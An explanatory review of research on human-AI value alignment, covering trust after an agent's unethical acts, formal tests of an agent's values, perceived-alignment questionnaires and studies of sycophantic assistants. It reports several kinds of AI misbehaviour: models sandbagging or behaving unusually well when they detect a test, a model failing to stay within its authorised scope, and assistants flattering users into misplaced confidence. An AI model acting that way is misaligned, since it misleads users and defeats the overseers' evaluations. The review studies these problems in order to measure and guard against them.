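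Trust lost through an agent's unethical acts may recover with time. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) had a person secretly play the AI in teams with two other people. The AI's unethical acts affected nearly all their measures of trust, but by the third mission trust in the AI had returned to its level after the first. The researchers first measured trust after that first mission, so if an unethical act had already lowered it, the recovery was only partial.

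In 14 interviews on ethics and trust in AI teammates for *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (Lopez, Textor and colleagues, 2023), pilots said that after such an act they would want to understand how the agent had reached its decision, though they doubted that they could. They would also expect it to show that it was improving or planned to improve. An apology or a denial doesn't explain the decision or show that the agent will do better. The pilots also seemed to think of the agent partly as a child who can't bear moral responsibility, so it is unclear what an apology from it would mean.

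These experiments involve moral limits that most people share, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues dealt with priorities on which decent people differ. An agent can probably keep a person's trust without ranking ten values the same way they do, but breaking a basic rule they share is much more damaging. People may not think about an agent's values until it breaks such a rule. Pusceddu and colleagues cite focus groups in which people were largely unaware that a robot's behaviour could conflict with their values, and so weren't worried about it.

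### When people's values conflict

Adapting to one person is simplest when nobody else is affected. Suppose two soldiers, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, search the town with the same robot. Whenever the chance of a threat is between 25% and 67%, the first wants the armoured vehicle and the second wants to go straight in. A robot that uses the average weight, 0.7, will send for the vehicle when the chance is above 43%. One soldier will still be disappointed each time they disagree, though not always the same one. If the robot adapts only to the first soldier, the second will be disappointed every time.

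None of the experiments above gave an agent partners with different values and varied whose values it followed, so we can only infer how much less a person would accept an agent that followed someone else's values. Kox's results suggest that the difference could be considerable, since participants thought less of a partner that put the mission ahead of their safety. Schelble's results suggest that an agent that breaks basic moral rules on behalf of its team may lose trust even within that team.

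People outside the team may have no say in the agent's priorities. Kox and colleagues give the example of a security robot that patrols a car park to prevent break-ins. The robot may suit the owner and still intrude on the privacy of everyone who parks there. If they distrusted the robot, it would be because of its purpose, so making it more accurate wouldn't satisfy them. They might also distrust the company that built it, since people programmed the robot's priorities.

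A person's own wishes can also conflict with each other. Bhat and Shi mention a rehabilitation robot that has to balance a patient's tolerance for pain against their long-term health. A robot that adapts to what the patient wants during each exercise may be pleasant to work with but delay their recovery. Bhat and colleagues add that a person's values may not be the best ones for the team's task, and suggest looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none.

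An agent that compromises will sometimes have to explain to someone why it put another person or goal first. Kox's experiment shows that such an explanation can lower trust. This isn't necessarily a failure because, as Kox and colleagues point out, knowing a partner's real priorities may help people judge how much to trust it. A scout who knows that the robot puts speed first can keep further back on dangerous ground. Participants in the experiment couldn't do this because they were told to stay as close to the robot as possible.

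## Can a person test an agent's values by interacting with it?

In Kox's experiment, participants learned their partner's priorities only after an explosive had gone off. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a way to check an agent's priorities beforehand, which they compare to a driving test. An examiner can't watch a learner on every road, so the test consists of a few manoeuvres that a bad driver would probably get wrong. The equivalent for values would be a short list of questions that a person could put to any agent, which would then pass or fail.

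The robot in the building searches tried to estimate a soldier's weights so that it could adapt to them. In Brown's problem, the agent has finished learning, and the person wants to know whether the result is acceptable. This is easier to answer because the tester doesn't need to find out exactly what the agent values. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) points out that such a test is especially relevant when a person and a robot do separate tasks, because in that case giving them the same reward function isn't enough.

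### What counts as aligned

Brown and colleagues call an agent aligned within e if, from every situation it could be in, its behaviour loses at most e points by the human's own scoring:

best achievable score − score of the agent's behaviour ≤ e

Both scores add up the points from the situation onward, with later points counting for less. If e is zero, the alignment is exact. The standard is demanding because it applies to every situation. An agent that does well on ordinary days but would choose badly after a rare fault isn't aligned, even if the fault has never happened.

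The definition concerns what the agent does, not why. Infinitely many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so the agent's function doesn't have to match the human's. It only has to belong to what Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward set, which contains every function whose best courses of action are all also best under the human's function.

The word "every" matters here too. Suppose an agent gives all outcomes zero points. The human's favourite plan then ties for best with every other plan. A tester who checked only that the agent found the right plan acceptable would pass the agent, even though it could choose that plan only by luck.

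### A worked example

Suppose an assistant agent can save someone time, sometimes by sharing their personal data with a company. The person counts +1 for each minute saved and −5 for each breach of privacy. The last column shows how an agent would score the same options if it counted each minute the same but each breach as −7.

| Option | Minutes saved | Breaches | Human's score | Agent's score |
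|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The human prefers A to B and C to A, so the tester gives the agent the same two choices. Let b be the agent's weight for a breach, with minutes weighted 1. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, because an agent that doubled both would make the same choices. If the agent prefers A to B, then 4 > 7 + b, so b is below −3. If it prefers C to A, then 12 + b > 4, so b is above −8. An agent that agrees with the human on both choices must therefore weight a breach between −8 and −3. The limits don't count as a pass, because an agent at exactly −8, for example, would be indifferent between A and C and might choose either.

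The agent at −7 passes, but if it later has to choose between A and D, it chooses A, while the human prefers D. The two questions were enough to check the choices they covered, but they didn't include D. If the test also asked "A or D?", this agent would fail, and the range would narrow to between −6 and −3.

Whether that is worth doing depends on e. The human loses one point if the agent chooses A over D, so an agent at −7 is still aligned within 1 for this choice. In any choice between two options that differ by one breach, an agent that passes the first two questions loses less than 3 points. The worst case is an agent close to −8, which would turn down a breach that saves almost eight minutes. For an approximate test, Brown and colleagues suggest leaving out questions on which the human's scores for the two options differ by less than e. With e set at 2, the tester would keep the first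 two questions and drop the one about D. A small loss can add up if the agent repeats the choice a hundred times, so the tester has to set e with the whole task in mind.

### Which questions allow an exact test

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can verify exact alignment with any of four kinds of question, provided the agent chooses consistently and scores the same features as the human:

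- The weights themselves. One question is enough. In the example, the tester asks for the two weights and checks that a breach costs the agent between three and eight times what a minute is worth.
- The points for single outcomes. The tester needs at most as many answers as there are features, and then solves for the weights. An agent that gives A 4 points and B none must weight a minute at 1 and a breach at −7.
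- The total score the agent expects from a situation. By subtracting what it expects from the situations that could come next, the tester finds the points for the situation itself, and from those the weights.
- Preferences between two courses of action, as in the example. The agent doesn't have to be able to state a formula, only to choose.

A few questions about a robot's preferences can be enough to test its values. In a simulated island world, a robot earns 50 points under the human's scoring for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each ordinary square it crosses and 50 for each square of water. Two questions can verify any consistent robot there: whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary squares, and whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water.

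Watching an agent act can't give the same certainty. Suppose an agent chooses between A and C by tossing a coin, and C is the aligned choice. The agent isn't aligned, but it will choose C ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries. More observations make such luck less likely but never rule it out, so no finite number can prove exact alignment. A tester who could read the probability of every action in every situation could prove it, but most real tasks have too many situations for that.

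This limits certainty, but actions can still be good evidence. Brown and colleagues also designed tests that put the agent in selected situations and check whether it takes one of the human's best actions. In simulated grid worlds, the best test was nearly always right, though it sometimes passed a misaligned agent. Such tests work because the situations are selected. Someone who sees an agent choose only between A and C all day learns that its breach weight is probably above −8, but learns nothing about whether it would accept B.

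### Two environments that stand for all the others

Option D showed that passing in one environment guarantees little about another. But Brown and colleagues prove that passing in two specially built environments can guarantee passing in every other environment with the same situations and human scoring, even if the available actions and their consequences differ.

The proof starts by rescaling the human's scores so that the worst situation gets 0 and the best gets 1. In every situation between these two, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble that ends in the best or worst situation. Suppose the human gives some situation 0.6 and the tester allows an error of 0.05. In the first environment, the gamble has a 55% chance of ending well, so an agent that shares the human's scores should stay. In the second, the chance is 65%, so it should gamble. An agent that does both must score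 the situation between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester sets the odds for each situation in this way, and the agent passes if it stays everywhere in the first environment and gambles everywhere in the second.

The allowed error has to be small because it can recur at every step. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, an error of 0.05 per step adds up to at most 0.5. The agent could underrate the best plan by 0.5 and overrate the plan it chooses by 0.5, so the chosen plan could be worth at most 1 point less to the human than the best one.

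In each of the two environments, the tester has to read the agent's complete plan, which includes a decision for every situation. The tester also has to be able to build any environment, and Brown and colleagues call such a tester "omnipotent". Their proof shows that an agent that passes is aligned, but an agent that fails might still behave acceptably. If the worst outcome of the gamble were, say, someone's death, nobody could build it in the real world, so a tester would have to simulate it and hope that the agent treated the simulation as real.

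### Consistent choices, shared features, truthful answers

The exact tests depend on the agent choosing as if it always maximised the same formula. Otherwise, a person can learn little from a few answers about what the agent will do in other situations. An agent that weights a breach at −5 in the morning and −10 in the afternoon could pass a morning test and then turn down C that afternoon.

The agent and the human also have to score the same features. Suppose the human counts sharing their location as a breach, but the agent counts only sharing names and addresses. The agent could answer every question about breaches correctly and still share the person's location every day. Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the human and the agent share the same features and combine them with simple weights. They argue that the features can be as complex as anything a neural network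 learns, and that newer methods let a robot notice when its features can't explain what a person wants and ask for the missing ones. These points help somewhat, but the robot can notice that a feature is missing only if something the person says or does reveals it.

Finally, the agent has to answer truthfully, but it can state a preference that it won't act on. The questions that allow an exact test are also the easiest to answer falsely. Actions are harder to fake, but observing them can't provide certainty.

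The human's values are also hard to specify, since few people could say how many minutes a breach of their privacy is worth. For a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues used a program that asks a person to choose between pairs of drives, estimates the weights behind those choices and reduces the questions to a short test. When another program with known weights stood in for the human, the best tests made no mistakes, and one of them used only six of the original 100 questions. In a pilot with real people's choices, the test was right 72% of the time. Inconsistency in people's choices may partly explain the lower accuracy, and it would affect any method based on those choices.

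People's priorities and circumstances change, so an agent that passes a test of its values may not stay aligned with those people. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents. The process has to fit abstract values to varied contexts and balance the demands of different groups. A pass in Brown's test applies to one person's scoring at one time, so it can only be part of that process.

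### Learning each other's values during the task

Another approach lets the person and the agent learn about each other while they work. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) provided an early mathematical model of this. In the model, the person acts partly to teach the robot what they want, and the robot takes this into account when interpreting their actions.

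*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea with 135 students. Each student commanded three robot scouts that had to find a safe path across an unknown map. The scouts could also save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect resources. The researchers gave each student percentages that set how much each of these four goals mattered. The scouts didn't know the percentages and began by assuming 25% for each goal.

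In each round, every scout proposed a move, and the student accepted or rejected it. The scouts assumed that an accepted proposal fitted the student's values better than a rejected one. They also assumed that the student was trying to teach them, so they learned from the student's choice of one combination of answers over the other seven possible ones. If a student accepted only the proposal to inspect a device, for example, the scouts raised their estimate of how much the student valued inspecting devices and lowered their estimates for the other goals.

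The scouts always proposed the plan they currently rated best, so if all three ignored the devices, a student who cared about devices could see the misunderstanding and correct it. The scouts could have learned faster by proposing the plans they were least sure about, but Yuan and colleagues expected such proposals to make them look unreliable and hide what they had learned so far.

One group of students saw only the proposals. A second also saw a brief reason for each, such as that a route was among the fastest. A third saw a full explanation, which included what the proposal would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimates had changed. The table's middle column shows how well the scouts' ranking of the four goals matched the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

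| Group | Scouts' estimate of the student's values | Student's estimate of the scouts' values |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | Did not improve during the game |
| Brief explanation | 0.4 | Improved |
| Full explanation | 0.5 | Improved, and was the most accurate |

The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant in the middle column. It was apparently enough for the scouts' learning that students had some idea of what each proposal was for.

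The last column is more relevant to whether a person can judge an agent's values by interacting with it. Students who saw only the scouts' proposals understood the scouts' priorities no better at the end than at the beginning, even after answering proposals round after round. Students who received full explanations had a settled and fairly accurate picture of those priorities by halfway through the game, and students who received brief explanations had one by about three quarters of the way through.

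The program generated these explanations from the scouts' actual estimates, so they were truthful, but a student who relied on them had no way to check that. The scouts were also always trying to adopt the student's values, so the experiment can't show whether people would detect an agent that kept different values. The students also worked from percentages the researchers had assigned, which are easier to apply consistently than a person's own mixed feelings about time and risk.

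Explanations did not significantly change how much students trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues suggest this was because the scouts always reached the destination. People may pay little attention to an agent's priorities as long as nothing goes badly wrong. Similarly, in the building searches, a mismatch mattered less when threats were rare.

### Language models and the three assumptions

Brown and Yuan worked with agents whose reward function a programmer could write down. All three of Brown's assumptions are harder to defend for agents built on language models, which have no such function to inspect.

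A tester can't count on an agent to express the same values every time. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models' answers to questions about values "swing" when researchers repeat the questions, although advanced models also seem to have a settled core. It treats a model's values as a range of possible answers with different probabilities. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses 115,000 pairs of prompts that present opposite sides of a public debate, and checks whether a model expresses the same underlying view in both. Consistency varied widely among the models tested. If the weight an agent gives a breach depends on how someone words the request, a tester has to ask each question many times and in many forms, which provides evidence but not certainty.

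One response is to keep a range of plausible formulas instead of looking for a single one. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to a language model's output. The researchers trained a model to write less toxic text, then paired its continuations of various prompts with those of the original model. Their program searches for reward functions that would score the trained model's version higher. Many functions do, so the program keeps all the plausible ones and gives each a probability, much as the two questions above left every weight between −8 and −3 possible.

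New pairs of texts should narrow that range, as the question about D did. If the range widens instead, the evidence may be contradictory or the type of formula may be wrong. The program also flags prompts unlike those it learned from, because its estimate is unreliable for them. As a final check, Bou and colleagues trained the original model again with the estimated reward, and report that toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

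They could make that comparison only because they knew the true reward, a toxicity-scoring program they had chosen themselves. Someone auditing an unfamiliar agent wouldn't have a true reward to compare the estimate with. The method also deals with single replies about a sentence long, whereas an agent takes many steps and sees the results of each.

### From what a model answers to what an agent does

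According to the survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), researchers often evaluate agents with sets of questions, as they do language models, and need to add simulated scenarios. An agent's answers may not match its conduct. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares the values that models state with their choices between two actions, one consistent with the value and one against it. The models still make these choices by answering questions, so the comparison does not measure their conduct directly.

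*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has agents carry out the actions. It contains 394 simulated software environments and 4,335 tasks, and each task sets two values against each other without mentioning either. For every task, psychologists checked two example solutions, one for each value, and two lists of signs that distinguish them. A language model then scores the agent's actions against both lists. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 60,000 runs.

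When four models were given the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, their priorities differed markedly between the two formats. An assistant might therefore weigh time against privacy differently when carrying out a task than when answering a tester's questions.

The 14 models came from ten model families but resembled each other more than one might expect. On one inventory of everyday values, family loyalty ranked in the top two for ten of the models, and privacy ranked in the bottom two for all 14. The low ranking means that the agents tended to favor the other value when a task set privacy against another value on the list, not that they often breached anyone's privacy. A person who cares as much about privacy as the one in the worked example would still want to know about this tendency.

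Priorities also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it act. Adding skills designed to steer the agent towards particular values changed its priorities even more. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) examines agents that use web pages, where the order of the options and other cues can affect which values the agents act on. A pass would therefore apply only to a model in a particular set-up, and the tester would have to repeat the test whenever the tools or instructions changed.

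Dong's benchmark describes an agent's priorities but doesn't rate them as good or bad, because its scoring is designed to treat the two values in each conflict as equally good. To turn it into a pass-or-fail test, a person would have to add their own scoring and a limit on how much they are prepared to lose, both of which Brown's definition starts from.

### Recognising the test, and staying within bounds

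A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on "sandbagging", in which language models strategically underperform on evaluations. A model that can do this in a test of its abilities could presumably also behave unusually well in a test of its values. Brown's proofs don't cover this case, because they assume that the agent applies the same formula during and after the test. Their two special environments would also be easy to detect, since nothing in ordinary work resembles a choice between staying put for ever and gambling on the best and worst outcomes. Dong's tasks at least hide which values are in conflict, though a model might still detect that the environment is artificial.

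Developers can also check whether an agent stays within its authorised scope, using only the systems, data and powers people have given it for the task, without assessing its values. Scope is easier to check than values because a record of the agent's actions can show whether it exceeded its scope, whatever its reasons. OpenAI shelved the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model had not reliably stayed within its scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

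But an agent can choose badly while staying within its scope. Google's Team Agent had permission to open the unfinished poster that it shared with the whole team. If the person in the worked example had authorised their assistant to share data whenever this saved time, choosing B over A would have broken no rule but still left the person two points worse off.

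## How is perceived value alignment measured, and when is the perception wrong?

An assistant can stay within its authority and still misjudge what its owner cares about. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical digital assistant that answers a lecturer's email while the lecturer is away. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The lecturer has refused such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in the lecturer's name. The lecturer refused those earlier requests for consistency, but in this case would have put care for the student first.

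The assistant had the precedents but not the values behind them. If the student accepts the refusal and the lecturer never reads the sent mail, the lecturer will go on believing that the assistant shares their values. This belief is perceived value alignment, and researchers can measure it without knowing whether it is true.

### From 1,429 statements to 13

Earlier studies of perceived alignment mostly used questions that their researchers had written and never validated, so nobody could compare the results. Hegemann and colleagues built the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to replace those questions. They started with statements from questionnaires on related topics, such as teamwork, cooperation and shared understanding, and narrowed them down in steps.

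| Step | Statements left |
|---|---|
| Collect statements from existing questionnaires | 1,429 |
| Reword them to fit any agent, and remove repetitive or irrelevant ones | 274 |
| Seven experts rate how relevant each statement is | 106 |
| About 600 people each rate an agent in one of six scenarios | 15 |
| About 260 other people rate agents in new scenarios | 13 |

The six scenarios included a self-driving car, a household robot, a travel planner and a care robot that enforced the buyer's health goals against a patient's will. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. They found two groups:

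- Value understanding is whether the agent seems to grasp what matters to the user and why. One of its eight statements is "[This system/agent] can put itself in my shoes."
- Value manifestation is whether the agent's actions and their results reflect what the user wants. One of its five statements is "[This system/agent] led me away from what I wanted."

People answer each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The five manifestation statements are all complaints, so the scoring subtracts each of those answers from 6. Suppose the lecturer discovers the refusal and answers the complaints with 5, 4, 5, 4 and 4. These become 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2, and their average, 1.6, is the manifestation score. If the lecturer's answers on understanding average 3.8, the overall score is the average of 1.6 and 3.8, which is 2.7.

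An agent that acted well (3.8) but showed little sign of understanding the lecturer (1.6) would also score 2.7. Hegemann and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both parts. The lecturer's pattern might mean that the agent lacks the ability or permission to act on what it understood, while the opposite pattern suggests that it explains itself badly. There are no typical scores yet, so we can only say whether a 2.7 is higher or lower than another agent's score.

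Both parts are statistically reliable, meaning that people answer the statements within each part consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 for manifestation and 0.89 for understanding. A six-statement version gives nearly the same overall scores, though the researchers have tested it only on the data they used to create it.

### What lowers a score

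To check that the scale detects misalignment, Hegemann and colleagues showed each of 658 people one of four scenarios. Two were videos of a self-driving car turning left across oncoming traffic. The car waited carefully before turning in one video and made a risky manoeuvre in the other. The other two scenarios were chats in which a travel-planning agent planned a budget trip to London. It planned the trip correctly in one chat, but in the other it chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget.

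The careful car scored 0.81 standard deviations higher than the risky one on manifestation, but only 0.24 higher on understanding. For the travel agents, the differences were 0.96 and 0.45. People evidently noticed the bad behaviour, and it affected their view of what the agent did more than of what it understood.

Neither pair isolates values. An agent that confuses two cities has made a mistake, and a traveller would be just as disappointed if it shared all their priorities. A low manifestation score could therefore mean either that the agent has different values or that it is bad at its job. The scale has yet to be tried on a pair like Kox's, where the same accident followed from either an error or a deliberate choice, which could help separate the two explanations.

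The correlations with trust raise the same doubt. Among 225 people who also filled in a trust questionnaire, overall trust correlated with manifestation at 0.64 and with understanding at 0.60. The strongest correlation, 0.67, was between manifestation and the agent's perceived reliability and competence. A related measure that allows for measurement error in the questionnaires was 0.76 for this pair. That is below the researchers' 0.85 cutoff for doubting that the two were distinct, but it is still high for a scale meant to measure something other than reliability.

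The division into two parts is also less certain than it looks. Two standard statistical rules suggested six and eight groups of statements, but the researchers chose two based on the shape of a graph. They also dropped 56 statements for being related to both groups, which makes the remaining ones look more separate. Wording may also have helped separate the groups, since complaints and compliments often form separate groups even when they concern the same thing. The only favourable statement in the manifestation group, about being able to influence the agent's decisions, fitted so poorly in the second sample that the researchers removed it. Still, the risky car changed one score much more than the other, which would be hard to explain if both measured the same impression.

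All the participants were from the United States or the United Kingdom, and they only observed agents, by watching short videos or reading chats. They then responded to statements such as "I was disappointed by how [this system/agent] interpreted my input", although they had given no input. The scale's definition requires people to have interacted with the agent, so the most important test, with people whose own email or travel plans are at stake, has not yet been done.

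### A month of chat and three probes

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied individual people much more closely. Their Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit is an interview procedure, not a questionnaire. It requires a record of a person's interactions with an agent, an independent account of the person's values, and a set of probes, which are examples of the agent's work for the person to criticise.

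They tried it with 20 people in their twenties, mostly students or young professionals. Each chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot with instructions to behave like a curious friend and no mention of values. They also answered 57 standard questions about 19 values, such as tradition, security and achievement. In a long interview, they then judged three things:

- Extraction: a map of the topics that the AI had found in their chats and linked to areas of life such as work and family.
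- Embodiment: answers the AI wrote as if it were them, mixed with others for comparison.
- Explanation: the AI's own answers to the 57 questions on their behalf, with its reasons.

In the second task, participants rated how much each answer resembled them on a scale up to 6, without knowing how the AI had produced it. On questions they had chosen themselves, answers based on their chats scored 4.8, answers based only on their survey scores got 4.6, and answers from a persona with opposite values got 2.3. But a persona with random values got 3.7, slightly above the middle of the scale, because its answers were often pleasant and general enough to suit anyone. The ratings also combined an answer's content and style, so an agent could raise its score by copying someone's style while getting their opinion wrong.

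The AI's answers to the 57 questions matched people's own answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. On a six-point scale, two people answering at random would come within one point 44% of the time, and more often if both favoured the same end. For one value, the freedom to develop one's own ideas, 75% of the AI's answers were within one point, yet agreement was almost no better than chance. Participants evidently gave similar answers about this value, so the AI could come close without knowing anything about the individual.

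Even so, 13 of the 20 finished the study believing that AI can understand human values. Most preferred a chart of their values based on their own survey answers, but five preferred the AI's version without knowing which was which. Some had misread survey questions, and one said she tended to choose the middle of any scale. So self-reports are an imperfect standard for judging the AI.

The explanations caused a subtler problem that Yun and colleagues call automation bias, or too much deference to a machine's judgement. One man rated the importance of his country's security and stability at 5 out of 6, but the AI gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." By contrast, a woman who had rated caring for nature at 5 thought the AI's 2 was fair, because she did little about it. The AI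 may have talked the man out of a real value, and the woman may have learned something about herself, but we can't tell from the interview transcripts alone.

For this reason, Yun and colleagues treat participants' comments only as evidence of perceived alignment. They also warn that an agent could reflect a person's values perfectly and still act against that person's interests. The study could not test this because Day had no hidden purpose and made no decisions for anyone.

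### Research on alignment rarely defines values

Questionnaires and interviews at least begin with an account of what values are, which many technical papers on value alignment lack. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% didn't explain what "values" meant, 82% used people's preferences in place of values, and 91% didn't identify a particular group whose values the AI should follow.

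In a typical method, developers show a rater two replies and train the model towards the one the rater prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences can serve as evidence of values but not as the target of alignment, because people form them from their values, norms and reasons. In the thesis extension example, the lecturer's past refusals were real preferences, but an assistant that reproduced them perfectly would still have sent the wrong email.

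The figure for preferences partly reflects how Smart and colleagues found the papers. They started from four influential papers about training models on human feedback and collected others that cited them, so an emphasis on preferences was likely. The figure for definitions is uncertain because the two people who coded each paper agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined values, which was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement). McKinlay and colleagues also found definitions "diverse and often shallow" in their larger review, although they had selected papers that attempted to define value alignment.

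Hegemann and colleagues define values, goals and preferences separately, but their scale doesn't measure them separately. All its manifestation statements are about actions or outcomes in one situation, so they are at the level of goals and preferences. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that users have to infer an agent's values because they can't observe them directly. A lecturer who had seen only the assistant's routine refusals would have had no reason to give it a low score.

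### Flattering assistants

Sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them, can raise people's opinion of an agent without the agent serving them any better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied it in advice about personal conflicts. They took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The 11 language models they tested sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

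The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined having one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. The table shows how flattering replies changed people's answers compared with non-flattering replies.

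| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint's two experiments, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality. Neither a neutral style nor being told that the reply came from an AI significantly weakened the effect on their judgement.

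Whether this approval was misplaced depends on the standard. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the flattering reply was misleading by their standard. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some of the participants may well have been in the right. The researchers also didn't ask participants about their values, so we can only infer that someone who cares about being a fair friend would probably not want an adviser that makes them less likely to apologise.

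It is also unclear whether flattery attracted people or criticism put them off, because the alternative reply in the imagined conflicts told them they were wrong. Later work suggests that criticism explains much of the difference. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, but fell once the replies became flattering. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an ordinary assistant received the highest average ratings for trust and satisfaction, ahead of two flattering versions. An objective version got lower trust ratings than the ordinary one (3.73 versus 4.26), and people who used it were more likely to become less confident.

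So obvious flattery can put people off, and an agent gains most from agreement that people don't recognise as flattery. People may also rate an agent lower for challenging them, even when they need the challenge. If the lecturer's assistant had questioned the refusal rule, it might have seemed less aligned than one that applied the rule without comment.

Making people suspicious of an agent isn't enough to protect them from its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how it influenced them. So a lower rating doesn't show that an agent has stopped influencing someone.

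Some effects may also appear only after the conversation in which people rate the agent. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that followed people over time and compared flattering, neutral and challenging AI with no AI. No rating of the agent would reveal the effect named in the title, because that effect is on people's relationships with others.

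Nobody in these experiments filled in the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, but a supportive adviser would probably score well on statements about putting itself in the user's shoes. Hegemann and colleagues propose studying whether developers could use the scale to train models, but they warn that a model trained to raise its score might learn to appear understanding instead of understanding people better. They recommend combining the score with behavioural measures that don't depend on the user's impression.

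### What a model states and what it chooses

Conversation can mislead people even when an agent doesn't flatter them, because they hear mainly what it says about its values. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* found discrepancies between the values models state and the actions they choose, and in Dong's benchmark, models' answers also differed from their conduct. An assistant might tell the lecturer that compassion matters more than rules, then apply the rule when the student's email arrives.

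An assistant's answers about its values can differ from its conduct without any deceit. When a question names compassion, the assistant knows which value is relevant, but it has to recognise this for itself when an email about a late thesis mentions only a deadline and a family emergency. It may fail to do so, or its instructions may give precedents more weight than its general answers suggest. In either case, a lecturer who judged it by its answers would be wrong about its conduct.

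Other common tests have the same limitation. Some researchers compare a model's opinions with survey answers from different groups of people, and others ask users to pick the better of two replies. Hegemann and colleagues point out that neither method shows whether a particular user would find the agent aligned with their own values. These methods also don't show what the agent will do with that user's inbox.

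Explanations can widen the gap between how aligned an agent seems and how it acts. Hegemann and colleagues expect that explanations may raise the understanding score without improving the manifestation score. If the assistant adds a thoughtful note about why it refused the student an extension, the lecturer may feel better understood even though the decision hasn't changed.

### Matching the evidence to the question

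A questionnaire is the right way to find out what people believe about an agent. To check whether those beliefs are correct, a researcher also needs a record of what the agent did, and those people's judgement of its actions once they know the circumstances and results.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | In the lecturer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person feel that the agent shares their values? | A questionnaire, with understanding and manifestation scored separately | The lecturer rates the assistant after using it for a month |
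| Does the agent act on the values it states? | Its statements, compared with a record of its actions | Its answers about compassion, compared with the emails it sent |
| Has it done what the person would have wanted? | The record, plus the person's own decision in each case | The lecturer decides on each request before seeing the assistant's reply |
| Is the person's approval misplaced? | All three, with the judgement repeated later | The lecturer rates the assistant, then reviews the emails and hears what happened to the students |
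| Will it do so in new situations? | Tests in situations chosen to make values conflict | The assistant answers invented requests in which consistency and care conflict |

When people review an agent's decisions, the order in which they see its reasons and results matters. Someone who reads the reasons first may adopt them, as the man in Yun's study seems to have done. If the lecturer decides before reading them, a disagreement is easier to interpret. The lecturer should see the results only after deciding, because people tend to judge a choice by how it turned out, like the simulated soldiers who lost trust in a cautious robot when the building was empty.

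The choice of cases also matters. Suppose the assistant answered 20 requests and the lecturer, deciding independently, agrees with 18 of the replies. If the other two requests were the only ones involving a family emergency, the assistant failed every time the lecturer's values conflicted, despite 90% agreement overall. A review should therefore include every unusual case and only a sample of the routine ones.

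A later judgement isn't necessarily the correct one. The lecturer's priorities may have changed in the meantime, either independently or through months of working with an agreeable assistant. Asking the student and colleagues would help, because the assistant has had less chance to influence their opinion. The student also knows what they lost because of the refusal, which neither the questionnaire nor the sent mail shows.
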